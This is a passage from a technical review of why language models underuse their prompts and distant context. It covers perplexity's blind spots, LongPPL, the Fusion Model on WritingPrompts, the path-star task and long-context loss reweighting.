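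An experiment can separate the two explanations only if the distant text is known to be useful. Sun and colleagues ensured this by copying the passage the model was about to predict into an earlier part of the input. The model predicted the passage almost perfectly if the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but got no benefit if it was more than 2,000 tokens back. The model failed to use the distant copy even though it contained the entire answer. Novels seldom repeat passages word for word, though, so the test is better evidence of what the model could do than of how much it lost on ordinary books.

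In a more natural test, the model was given an opening and had to choose which of six 128-token passages came next. The five wrong passages came from elsewhere in the same book. Context beyond 2,000 tokens did not improve its choices, and the model often preferred continuations that were obviously wrong to a human reader.

### Why perplexity hides prompt neglect

Suppose a model makes full use of its prompt and has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token. Suppose also that the prompt matters for only 5 per cent of tokens, and that it lowers the loss on each of these by 2 nats, making each about seven times as probable. A second model that ignores the prompt but is otherwise identical has an average loss that is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 nats higher, so its perplexity is 22.2 instead of 20.1.

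That small difference adds up over a whole story. A story of 700 tokens contains 35 that depend on the prompt, and the loss on them totals 70 nats. The model that ignores the prompt therefore assigns the true story a probability lower by a factor of e^70, or about 10^30. A reader would notice those 35 tokens, because they include the names, objects and events that connect the story to its premise.

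A model that ignores the prompt can also make up for the loss elsewhere. The perplexity gap between GPT-2 and the Fusion Model amounts to 0.17 nats per word, which is more than ignoring the prompt adds to the loss per word in this example. If a model that ignored every premise improved by that much in grammar and local word choice, it would have a better perplexity than one that used them all.

Measurements on long documents confirm that perplexity is a poor guide to how well a model understands them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can process only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for long documents, although it could not handle the long documents at all. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists two more studies in which perplexity on long texts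 did not reflect how well models understood them.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to averaging over all tokens. In their test, a model must look up a value in a long list of labelled lines and state it in a full sentence. Most of the sentence repeats the wording of the question, so a model can predict that part without the list. Perplexity on the value closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence was almost unrelated to it.

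Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues identify the important tokens by their gain. A token's gain is its log probability given the full context minus its log probability given only a short stretch of recent text. This is the gain defined above, computed for each token, with the context truncated instead of the prompt removed. In government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens had a gain of more than 2 nats.

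Some tokens gain a lot but remain improbable, for example rising from one in a million to one in a thousand. A second condition requires that the token be reasonably likely given the full context. The two conditions together separated answers from other tokens in the look-up test with 98.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent for the gain alone. Perplexity computed only on the selected tokens, called LongPPL, had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a standard set of long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity on the same reports had almost no correlation with them.

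LongPPL can also show whether a model's low gain was avoidable. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to follow models with 31 million to 821 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained the models first on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then on sequences of about 32,000. Loss on a fixed set of tokens that depend on distant text kept falling during the second stage. The text was the same throughout, so earlier versions of the models had been missing something predictable, although a general improvement in prediction could account for part of the fall.

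The method can miss relevant tokens because it relies on another model to select them. Qiao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and kept a token only if the full context reduced that model's loss by more than 2 nats. If Llama-3.1-8B also fails to use some kind of distant information, the tokens that depend on that information are left out. The measure can therefore show that one model uses distant text less than another, but not that the better model uses enough of it.

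### Long-dependent tokens in generated text

Comparing a model's output with human writing avoids part of this difficulty. If a model's distribution matched that of human text, its samples would have the same statistical properties, including the frequency of long-dependent tokens. These are tokens that are likely given the full context but unlikely given only the local context.

*Coherence boosting* made this comparison for GPT-2 Large. It counts a token as long-dependent if the model gives it a probability of at least 20 per cent with the full context and less than 5 per cent with only the preceding 20 tokens, about one sentence. The model received the first sentence of each of 5,000 web articles and continued it for up to 200 tokens. GPT-2 Large then scored both its own continuations and the human originals:

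| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Long-dependent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 23.53 | 3.28% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.48 | 3.62% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.60 | 4.15% |
| Human | 13.19 | 4.03% |

Plain sampling produced 19 per cent fewer long-dependent tokens than human authors did, and nucleus sampling produced 10 per cent fewer. A 200-token passage of human text has about eight such tokens, and a plain sample of the same length has between six and seven. The difference is small, but these tokens tie a passage to what came before.

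Lowering the temperature to 0.9 raised the frequency of long-dependent tokens above the human level, although this did not change how the model processes distant text. The frequency probably rose because a token must have a probability of at least 20 per cent to count as long-dependent, and a lower temperature makes the model draw improbable tokens less often. A frequency close to the human one therefore does not prove that a model uses distant text properly.

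Only plain sampling tests the model's own distribution, because the other methods alter it. But plain sampling lets errors build up. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on long passages it had generated. For an accurate model, the two numbers would be about equal.

They explain how a model with a low loss can still produce such text. An otherwise perfect model might have a 1 in 200 chance at every token of switching permanently to random words. This fault would raise the loss on real text by only about 0.005 nats per token, but 63 per cent of the model's 200-token passages would switch to random words at some point. Since random words don't depend on earlier text, a shortage of long-dependent tokens could come from these passages as well as from the model ignoring distant text at each step. The comparison also counts everything more than 20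 tokens back as distant, including the model's own earlier sentences, so it does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and larger models may not share its shortfall. *Coherence boosting* also tested models on passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. It penalised the short-context prediction and measured which penalty weight gave the best accuracy. That weight fell from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3, so the larger model needed less correction for neglecting distant text.

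Vakilian and colleagues also measured minimal context length in the written reasoning of s1, a 2025 model that works through problems step by step. Short contexts were enough slightly more often than in their other datasets. This could mean that s1 makes too little use of the problem statement, but step-by-step reasoning also restates intermediate results, which makes it correct to rely on the recent lines.

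## How prompt neglect produces off-topic and generic text

A model that ignores its prompt can still predict the next token from the output prefix. This prediction averages over all the prompts that could have led to the same prefix. The averaging can produce either off-topic or generic text, depending largely on the decoding method.

### An average over prompts

For real text, the law of total probability gives the prompt-free prediction exactly:

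p(y_t | y_<t) = Σ p(x | y_<t) p(y_t | x, y_<t), with the sum over all possible prompts x

The first factor is a prompt's weight, which is its probability given the output so far. The second is the right prediction for that prompt. A word that suits most prompts, such as "said", keeps a high probability in the average. The word "queen" may be very likely after one prompt, but it loses most of its probability when that prediction is averaged with those for thousands of prompts without a queen.

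Suppose a system receives 100 different prompts equally often, and each reply is a single token. People answer each prompt with a reply specific to it 60 per cent of the time, and with a stock reply that fits all 100 prompts the other 40 per cent. Without the prompt, the stock reply has probability 100 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4, the same as with the prompt. Each specific reply has probability 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006.

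Greedy decoding with the prompt picks the specific reply, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Without the prompt it picks the stock reply every time, even though people prefer the specific reply for every one of the 100 prompts. Sampling without the prompt gives the stock reply 40 per cent of the time, as people do, but 59.4 per cent of the time it gives a reply meant for one of the other 99 prompts. Methods that trim or sharpen the distribution fall in between:

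| Prediction and decoding method | Stock reply | Reply for this prompt | Reply for another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the prompt, greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With the prompt, sampling | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Prompt-free, greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt-free, temperature 0.5 | 97.8% | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| Prompt-free, top-k with k = 10 | 88.1% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Prompt-free, sampling | 40% | 0.6% | 59.4% |

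Most models that neglect the prompt still use it a little. Suppose the model's prediction is a mixture that gives weight w to the prompt-free prediction and 1 − w to the correct one. The stock reply has probability 0.4 whatever w is, while the right reply's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.594w. Once w passes about 0.34, the right reply's probability drops below 0.4 and greedy decoding switches to the stock reply for all 100 prompts. At that point, the right reply is still more than 60 times as probable as it would be without the prompt. With sampling, the share of off-topic replies rises gradually with w, reaching about 20 per cent at the same point.

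Generic replies are a familiar problem in dialogue research, and some researchers use mutual-information scoring to penalise them. Fan and colleagues saw something similar in a language model they trained to write story premises without a prompt. When they sampled from it with k = 10, many of its premises began with "the man", whereas human premises were often set in particular fantasy worlds, such as those of Harry Potter or Game of Thrones.

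### Why off-topic text stays off topic

A real reply has many tokens, and each one changes the weights in the average. By Bayes' rule, a prompt's weight is proportional to its overall frequency times the probability that it would have produced the prefix:

p(x | y_<t) ∝ p(x) p(y_<t | x)

Suppose the system samples the first word of a reply that people give only to prompt 37. The weight of prompt 37 then rises from 0.01 to 1. The prompt-free prediction, which was vague before this word, now confidently continues the wrong reply, and every later word fits the words before it.

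A stock opening, by contrast, has the same probability of 0.4 under every prompt, so all 100 weights stay at 0.01. It carries no information about the prompt, so the model predicts the next sentence from the same broad average as the first.

In a story, the evidence for a premise builds up word by word. Suppose each word of an opening is 1.2 times as probable under some premise about a family as under the premise about the queen. After 50 words, the opening is 1.2^50, or about 9,000, times as probable under the family premise. Similarly, a few sentences into the story about the father who might visit, the prefix points strongly towards more about the father, and only the prompt still points towards the queen. A model that gave the prompt too little weight in the first sentence therefore has even more evidence to overcome by the fifth.

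The direct effect of the prompt also seems to weaken as the text grows. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* compares a model's internal vectors along the same human-written continuation placed after two different prompts, so any difference must come from the prompts. In trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference after t tokens shrank roughly as t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At those rates, 5 to 10 per cent of the difference at 16 tokens remains at 1,024 tokens.

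When the models wrote freely, however, the language of the prompt could still be identified from their output. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* takes this as consistent with the idea that a prompt's later influence passes mainly through the generated text. If so, an opening that follows the premise keeps the story on it, but once the opening strays, the premise has lost its main way of correcting the story. The models were small, though, and internal vectors are only an indirect guide to the words a model will choose.

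### WritingPrompts and the Fusion Model

Fan and colleagues encountered prompt neglect when they trained story generators on WritingPrompts, a dataset they collected from Reddit. They scraped three years of posts, removed automated and deleted ones, and kept stories of at least 30 words. A prompt could have several stories. They used 272,600 stories for training, 15,620 for validation and 15,138 for testing, and cut each story off at 1,000 words.

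Fan and colleagues found that standard encoder-decoder models trained on these pairs of premises and stories learned to "ignore the prompt and focus solely on modeling the stories". They suggest that the links between neighbouring words are easier to learn than the loose link between a premise and its story. One premise in the collection is "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest". Its story opens with a light breeze that carries the smell of dust and old stone, and the Warrior appears only in the second sentence. The opening suits a fantasy tale, but almost none of it follows from the premise, so a network trained on it learns little about how to use premises.

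Their remedy was model fusion. They first trained a convolutional encoder-decoder on the task and froze its parameters. They then trained a second encoder-decoder that also received the internal vectors of the first. Write h_t^pre for the frozen network's vector at step t and h_t^train for the second network's vector. The combined model joins the two end to end and scales every entry by a gate:

g_t = σ(W [h_t^train ; h_t^pre] + b)

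h_t = g_t ∘ [h_t^train ; h_t^pre]

Here W and b are learned parameters, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a gate value near 0 nearly removes an entry from the prediction, and a value near 1 keeps it almost unchanged. Further layers turn h_t into the logits.

An earlier method, cold fusion, used a frozen language model that received no source text. Fan and colleagues instead froze a complete encoder-decoder, which received the premise but had learned to make little use of it. This design uses the same competition for credit that causes explaining away. The frozen network already predicts the easy words well, so most of the remaining loss comes from words it predicts badly, and the second network can improve the result mainly by learning those.

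Gate values for a story with the premise "Gates of Hell" fit this account. The frozen network contributed most to common words and punctuation, and the second network to rare words such as "horned" and "robe". But this is one story, and rare words are hard to predict with or without a premise, so the gate values alone don't prove that the second network had learned to use premises.

Fan and colleagues therefore tested the link to the premise directly, with two new measures. The first, prompt ranking, compares a story's true premise with nine random ones, and See and colleagues later applied it to GPT-2. On 1,000 test stories, the Fusion Model ranked the true premise first more often than any other model in Fan and colleagues' comparison.

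For the second measure, human judges matched three generated stories with their three premises, presented in shuffled order. Random guessing would get all three right one time in six. Each model supplied 105 stories of 150 words, and 15 judges answered each question. Fusion raised the judges' accuracy by 7 per cent over the same encoder-decoder without fusion.

The second network nearly doubled the number of parameters, so the improvement could have come from size alone. To check, Fan and colleagues averaged the predictions of two separately trained encoder-decoders. This ensemble had 270 million parameters, slightly more than the Fusion Model's 255 million, but it did not help the judges. The two had nearly the same perplexity, 36.56 for the Fusion Model and 36.93 for the ensemble. That difference is 0.01 nats per word, or about 7 nats over an average story.

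The other perplexities show the reverse problem, a large difference that comes only partly from the premises. A language model that never received the premise had a perplexity of 51.18, against 37.94 for the encoder-decoder without fusion, a gap of 0.30 nats per word. The model that wrote premises had a perplexity of 63, so an average premise contains at most about 118 nats of information, or 0.16 nats per word of story. Nearly half of the gap, if not more, must therefore come from better modelling of the stories themselves.

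Fusion visibly changed some stories. Given the premise that scientists have discovered something terrible, the Fusion Model wrote a scene in which a scientist shows colleagues a virus that could destroy a planet. But Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the premise stayed much the same at every step, concentrated on a few prominent words. In a translation model, by contrast, attention tends to move to a different source word at each step. The Fusion Model seems to have used the premise as a fixed list of topic words, which can help it include a scientist but gives it little help with the order of events.

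The judges did about as well at matching premises to stories from a retrieval system, which found the most similar premise in the training data and returned the story a person had written for it. However, the Fusion Model could produce any number of relevant stories for one premise, while the retrieved stories quickly became less relevant after the first few.

### What pretraining changed

See and colleagues repeated the prompt-ranking test a year later. The Fusion Model ranked the true premise first for 39.8 per cent of stories and GPT-2 for 80.16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The Fusion Model's figure is in some doubt, because Fan and colleagues had reported only 16.3 per cent for the same model. When See and colleagues asked why, Fan and colleagues suggested that their code might have changed between the experiments and its release.

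Even the Fusion Model's pass rate of 39.8 per cent is low for such a lenient test. The nine wrong premises are random, so a single topic word can be enough to rule them out. The test also adds up the evidence from a whole story, and a model passes if the true premise scores even slightly higher than the others.

GPT-2 did better than the Fusion Model with less than half the parameters and no special mechanism for premises. It trained first on 40 gigabytes of web text, about 45 times as much data as the Fusion Model used, and then on WritingPrompts. Pretraining therefore seems to reduce prompt neglect more than fusion does, although the transformer design may account for part of the difference.

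GPT-2's generated sentences were also closer in meaning to the premise than the Fusion Model's at every value of k in top-k sampling, and its stories mentioned more of the people and places that the premise named. But for k below 100, GPT-2 generally repeated more of the premise's wording than human authors did, and See and colleagues note that very strong dependence on a prompt is not always desirable.

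Pretraining helped much less with repetition. With k = 10, only 42.4 per cent of the words in the Fusion Model's stories were distinct, against 60 per cent in human stories, and GPT-2 was almost as repetitive. Both models came close to the human level when they sampled from their full distributions. Relevance to the premise and variety of wording are thus partly separate problems. In the 100-prompt example, too, sampling without the prompt produces exactly as many stock replies as people do, but nearly all of its specific replies are wrong.

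### Answers that barely depend on the retrieved documents

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) also found, in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, that a system can produce plausible text while ignoring part of its input. They built a system that writes paragraph-long answers to open-ended questions from a Reddit forum. A search component finds seven relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a transformer with 486 million parameters writes an answer from the passages and the question. The system had the best results on the public leaderboard at the time.

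They then replaced the seven passages with random ones from Wikipedia, without retraining the system. Its score on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with reference answers in the same order, fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. ROUGE-L is a poor measure on this task, since copying the question five times scored 20.0, above one established retrieval system. But human judges also saw little difference. In one comparison, 40 per cent of their ratings favoured the answers based on relevant passages, 33 per cent favoured those based on random passages, and the rest were ties. When the sampling setting allowed more varied answers, 37 per cent favoured the answers based on random passages and 31 per cent favoured those based on relevant ones.

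Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the system was using its passages. Of the nouns and numbers in its answers, 34.4 per cent appeared in the relevant passages but not in the question. When the system was given random passages instead, the overlap with the relevant ones was still 31.7 per cent, even though it had never received them. An answer about shielding electronics will share many words with an encyclopaedia article on the subject whether or not the writer has read it.

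The system did use the question, so it neglected only part of the prompt, the retrieved passages. This may not be a failure of learning. Krishna and colleagues point out that the reference answers overlap little with the retrieved passages, so training gave the model little reason to depend on them. They also found that at least 81 per cent of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, which let the model answer from memory. In both cases the passages add little to what the question and the model's parameters already supply. The question and memorised knowledge account for most of the displacement, and the output prefix may play only a small part.

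With the less varied setting, judges preferred the human reference answers to the system's by 68 to 14 per cent. In interviews, they said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

### Summary words that do not need the article

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, measured how much each token of a generated summary depends on the source article. They studied BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder, on XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. For every token, they compared the full model's prediction with two predictions made without the article, one from BART before it had learned to summarise and one from the finished summariser with its input removed.

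In one summary, the prime minister David Cameron urges Londoners to vote for the Conservatives in an election for mayor. The first of the article-free models gave these probabilities to four of its words:

| Word | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| "Cameron", after "David" | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "mayoral" | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| "for", after "vote" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Khan", after "Sadiq" | 0.99 | 0.99 |

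Xu and Durrett sorted all the tokens by adding up the absolute differences between two predictions over the whole vocabulary. This sum is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for completely different ones. For 17.6 per cent of tokens, both article-free predictions were within 0.5 of the full model's. For 69.6 per cent, both were further away, so by this measure BART depended on the article for most tokens.

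Most of the tokens in the 17.6 per cent look harmless. Half were prepositions, determiners and similar words, and others completed familiar names, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Xu and Durrett also caution that a close match shows only that the model could have made the prediction without the article. The full model may still have used it.

A smaller group of tokens, 2.1 per cent, is closer to the stock reply. For these tokens, the summariser's predictions without its article matched the full model's, but those of BART before summarisation training did not, so the summariser must have learned them from the training summaries. About 0.5 per cent of those summaries begin with a phrase that introduces a series of letters from African journalists. Xu and Durrett found that the summariser had memorised parts of this phrase and could produce them without an article.

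### Prompt adherence in recent models

These experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, from 2021 or earlier. By 2026, small open-weight models followed most of the explicit requirements in a short-story prompt. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave six of them 160 human-written tasks. One task asks for a story about an android on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. The story must address her as "you", include the phrase "cold silicon dawn", and end as she opens a room full of sleeping children. Larger language models scored each requirement 1 if the story met it, 0.5 if the story partly met it and 0 if it did not. The average score was 0.852.

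That score isn't comparable with prompt ranking, and a required phrase is much easier to follow than a loose premise. In the second half of the experiment, which bears more directly on drift, Singh and colleagues gave the same models the same requirements one at a time over five to nine turns, and the models wrote a new response after each. Adherence in the final stories fell to 0.742, and the average score for structure and coherence fell from 3.23 to 2.76 out of 5. Both scores fell for all six models.

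Structure was still worse in the 180 pairs of stories that met the same share of requirements. One likely reason is that the earlier drafts constrain the later ones. A model may have written several scenes about a human heroine before a later requirement makes her an android, which it then has to fit into a plot that did not prepare for it. But the gradual version also adds turns and much more text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the drafts from the drift that chat models show in any long conversation.

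For much longer stories, researchers have better measurements of consistency than of adherence. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 prompts, some of them based on WritingPrompts, that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used an automatic checker to search the stories for contradictions. GPT-5 wrote 9,050 words on average, with 0.09 detected contradictions per story, or about one for every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 per story at a similar length. Both are 2025 models, and their stories are about 60 times as long as the 150-word samples in the earlier experiments. These results show that the models keep track of their own text, but they don't measure how closely the models follow the prompt, since a story can ignore its premise without contradicting itself.

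Some failures to follow a prompt involve stopping too early rather than drift. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models from 2024 for texts with 100 sections. GPT-4o mini wrote 7 sections on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2, yet a language model used as a judge scored the content of their stories at 87 and 89 per cent respectively. Other researchers cited in the paper partly blame a shortage of long outputs in the training data, which is a different cause from a prefix that displaces the prompt.

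Generic prose can also have a cause other than prompt neglect. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, observe that stories by current assistants are often stylistically generic and explain too much. They attribute this to training that rewards helpful, honest and direct answers, while fiction often depends on deception and ambiguity. Such a story may include every detail of its premise and still sound like many others. Swapping in the wrong premise, as in prompt ranking, would help tell the two causes apart, because a model that neglects its prompt would give the story nearly the same probability under either premise.

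## How next-token training can leave the prompt underused

Using the prompt well lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, so training should favour it. Researchers have given several reasons why training may still fall short: most tokens can be predicted without the prompt, the same parameters have to handle contexts of every length, and teacher forcing can make most of an output trivial to predict. Some have also changed the loss to see whether models then learn more from distant text.

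### Few tokens need the prompt

Training works by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Because the loss is an average over tokens, the gradient is an average too:

∇L = (1/T) Σ ∇ℓ_t, where ℓ_t = −ln p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Since predicting most tokens takes little distant text, most terms in this sum concern local patterns, and the parameters change mainly to fit those. The model should therefore learn grammar and local word choice well but little about how to use a prompt.

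However, if using the prompt helps predict 5 per cent of tokens and does no harm elsewhere, training keeps pushing the model towards using it, even though the gradient is small. The argument then predicts that the model will learn to use the prompt slowly rather than neglect it permanently.

These tokens' share of the gradient can also grow. When the correct token has probability p, the loss pushes its logit up with strength 1 − p. Early in training, p is close to zero everywhere, so the prompt-dependent tokens supply about 5 per cent of the total push. Suppose the model later gives the other tokens a probability of 0.9 and the prompt-dependent ones 0.1. The prompt-dependent tokens then supply 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32 per cent. In real text the share grows less, because many words are hard to predict even with the full context. The gradients from those words stay large,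 and although they mostly cancel out over many examples, they add noise to every step.

Qiao and colleagues found that the loss on tokens that depend on distant text was still falling late in training, which is consistent with slow learning. *Coherence boosting* also predicts that models are least sensitive to distant text when they are undertrained. Slow learning can still matter in practice, because training can end before a model has fully learned to use distant text.

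The premise that few tokens need distant text is also open to question. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the context length of three models and found that, in almost all settings, more than 40 per cent of tokens became more probable, outnumbering those that became less probable. But this figure includes even very small improvements, many of the changes may be noise, and large gains from distant text are still rare.

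The objection about slow learning is weaker when the prompt and the nearby text predict the same token. When a network learns a frequent feature first, the examples containing it then supply little gradient for learning anything else, just as "phone" kept "flowers" weak. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with a small network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. In one version of the data, the network needed both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly, the horizontal position was enough, and the network ignored the vertical one. This mechanism can explain why a model relies on nearby text when the prompt would predict the next token equally well. It doesn't explain why a model would neglect the prompt on tokens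 that only the prompt helps predict, because the loss on those tokens stays high while the model ignores the prompt.

### One set of parameters for every context length

*Coherence boosting* offers a different argument, which starts from the way a training program cuts up text. It typically takes sequences of a fixed length, say M + 1 tokens, from a large corpus. The model predicts the second token of a sequence from one token of context, the third from two, and the last from M. If L_k is the average loss with k tokens of context, training minimises

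L(θ) = (1/M) Σ L_k(θ), with k running from 1 to M

The same parameters θ appear in every term. At a minimum of this average, no small change to θ can lower the loss at one context length without raising it at another. But when the model answers a prompt, only its prediction from the full context matters, and the parameters that are best on average may not be the best for that prediction.

*Coherence boosting* supports this with a derivation. Suppose we slightly raise the weight of L_M, the loss with the longest context, and shrink the other weights to compensate. At the new optimum, L_M changes at the rate

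−c gᵀA⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of L_M, A is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and c is a positive constant. This rate is never positive, so giving long contexts more weight can only help them. It is zero if g is zero, which means that the original optimum was already optimal for the longest context, at least locally.

A large enough model can meet that condition. Predicting from 20 tokens and predicting from 1,000 are separate tasks because the inputs differ, so nothing prevents one network from doing both as well as possible. The correction that worked best in *Coherence boosting* shrank as models grew, as one would expect if larger models had less need to trade accuracy at one context length for accuracy at another. But larger models could also use distant text better for other reasons.

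The argument is also limited because very short contexts have little influence on the parameters. With M = 1,024, contexts of 20 tokens or fewer make up only 2 per cent of the terms in the average. The argument does not explain why the Fusion Model made little use of its premises either, because that model had the whole premise available for every word.

### Teacher forcing and the path-star task

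Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which teacher forcing leads a model to ignore the crucial part of its prompt, described in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The task uses a path-star graph, in which D arms lead from one start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then gives the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal.

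Suppose there are two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8, and the goal is 8. The correct output is 7, 5, 1, 8. During training, the model predicts each node from the prompt and the correct earlier nodes:

| Correct output so far | Next node | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from the goal, from 8 to 1 to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Look up the only edge that leaves 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Look up the only edge that leaves 1 |

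Only the choice of 5 over 3 requires the goal. Each later node can be found with a single lookup from the node before it, so the output prefix explains the goal away. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to use the goal only from the first choice. That choice requires several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup usually makes the answer wrong, so a partly correct method gets no credit. If each of five steps had 10 candidate operations, the model would have 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. In such a case, training may have no small but helpful gradient to follow.

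Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and the recurrent network Mamba from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Each training set had 200,000 graphs of one shape, with the nodes numbered differently in each. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the correct arm only about 1/D of the time, which is chance for a graph with D arms. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs even with two arms of five nodes. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first node, they nearly always followed its arm to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

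The models were capable of the task. When they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, finding each node took only one lookup and accuracy rose sharply. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens so that the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. In most cases the models could not fit even the training data this way, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples.

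In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found that small changes make the task learnable. Frydenlund trained eight-layer decoder-only transformers on up to 100 million freshly generated graphs. The models failed to learn the original task even on graphs with nine nodes. On small graphs, they learned it when Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier output tokens in training. They also learned it when the goal could be any node on the arm, or when the training graphs had arms of different lengths.

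Models can learn the task when the goal or the arm length varies, even though the shortcut is still available, so the shortcut alone does not make the task unlearnable. Frydenlund argues that a model needs easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is sometimes one edge from the start and sometimes two or three, the model can learn the one-step search first and build on it. Frydenlund does not explain why the easier versions are necessary. Every method also failed as the graphs grew.

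In another of Frydenlund's experiments, the models had to begin by listing the first and last node of every arm. They could find and sort the first nodes, but usually failed to match them with the right last nodes. Matching them only requires following edges, so the failure suggests that choosing an arm is not the hard part.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with fiction. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The author has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory that precede it. The model may therefore learn to invent conflicts at random and then force a resolution on them. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that this is hard to test, and Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded or at least extremely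 limited.

Ordinary prompts seem closer to the versions of the task that models can learn. A premise about a queen makes the word "queen" more likely without any chain of lookups, and a large collection of stories contains both easy and subtle links to their premises. The path-star task shows that teacher forcing can cause lasting neglect of a prompt, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in prose.

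### Giving long-dependent tokens more weight

If the tokens that need distant text have too little influence on training, an obvious remedy is to increase their weight in the loss. Fang and colleagues did this with a loss they call LongCE:

LongCE = −(1/n) Σ w_i ln p(x_i | x_<i)

w_i = min( p(x_i | full context) / p(x_i | last K tokens), γ )

They set K to 4,096 and the maximum weight γ to 5. A token with a probability of 0.6 given the full context and 0.2 given the short context has a weight of 3, while a token that is equally probable in both has a weight of 1. If a tenth of all tokens had the maximum weight and the rest had a weight of 1, that tenth would have 36 per cent of the total weight instead of 10 per cent.

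Fang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sequences of about 32,000 tokens from books or research papers, once with the ordinary loss and once with LongCE. They tested them on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, on LongEval, the task of looking up a value in a long list of lines, and on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tests. After 200 training steps, the scores with the ordinary loss and with LongCE were:

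| Model and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

LongCE helped in every case, but by very different amounts. Part of Mistral's gain on LongEval came from a smaller decline during training. Between steps 50 and 200, its score fell from 26 to 12 with the ordinary loss and from 36 to 26 with LongCE. The method also has to predict every token a second time from the short context, which added about 80 per cent to the computation. Other settings reduced the increase to 36 per cent with almost no loss in performance. Fang and colleagues found no harm to performance on tasks of normal length.

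LongCE computes its weights with the model being trained, so it gives no extra weight to tokens that need distant information the model does not use. If distant text lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.1, the weight is only 0.5, and the loss puts less emphasis on this mistake.

Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, avoid the problem with misleading text by scoring each token with an absolute difference:

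s_i = | ln p_short(x_i) − ln p_long(x_i) |

Their example is a sentence from *One Hundred Years of Solitude* in which the character Melquíades returns after an absence of 10,000 tokens. The loss on "Mel", the first piece of the name, is 4.84 nats for a model with 8,000 tokens of context and 3.76 for one with 32,000. The difference, 1.08, is the score. Both models predict the later piece "ades" easily, so its score is almost zero.

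They turned the scores into weights in two ways. Dense weighting mixes the scores with equal weights for all N tokens:

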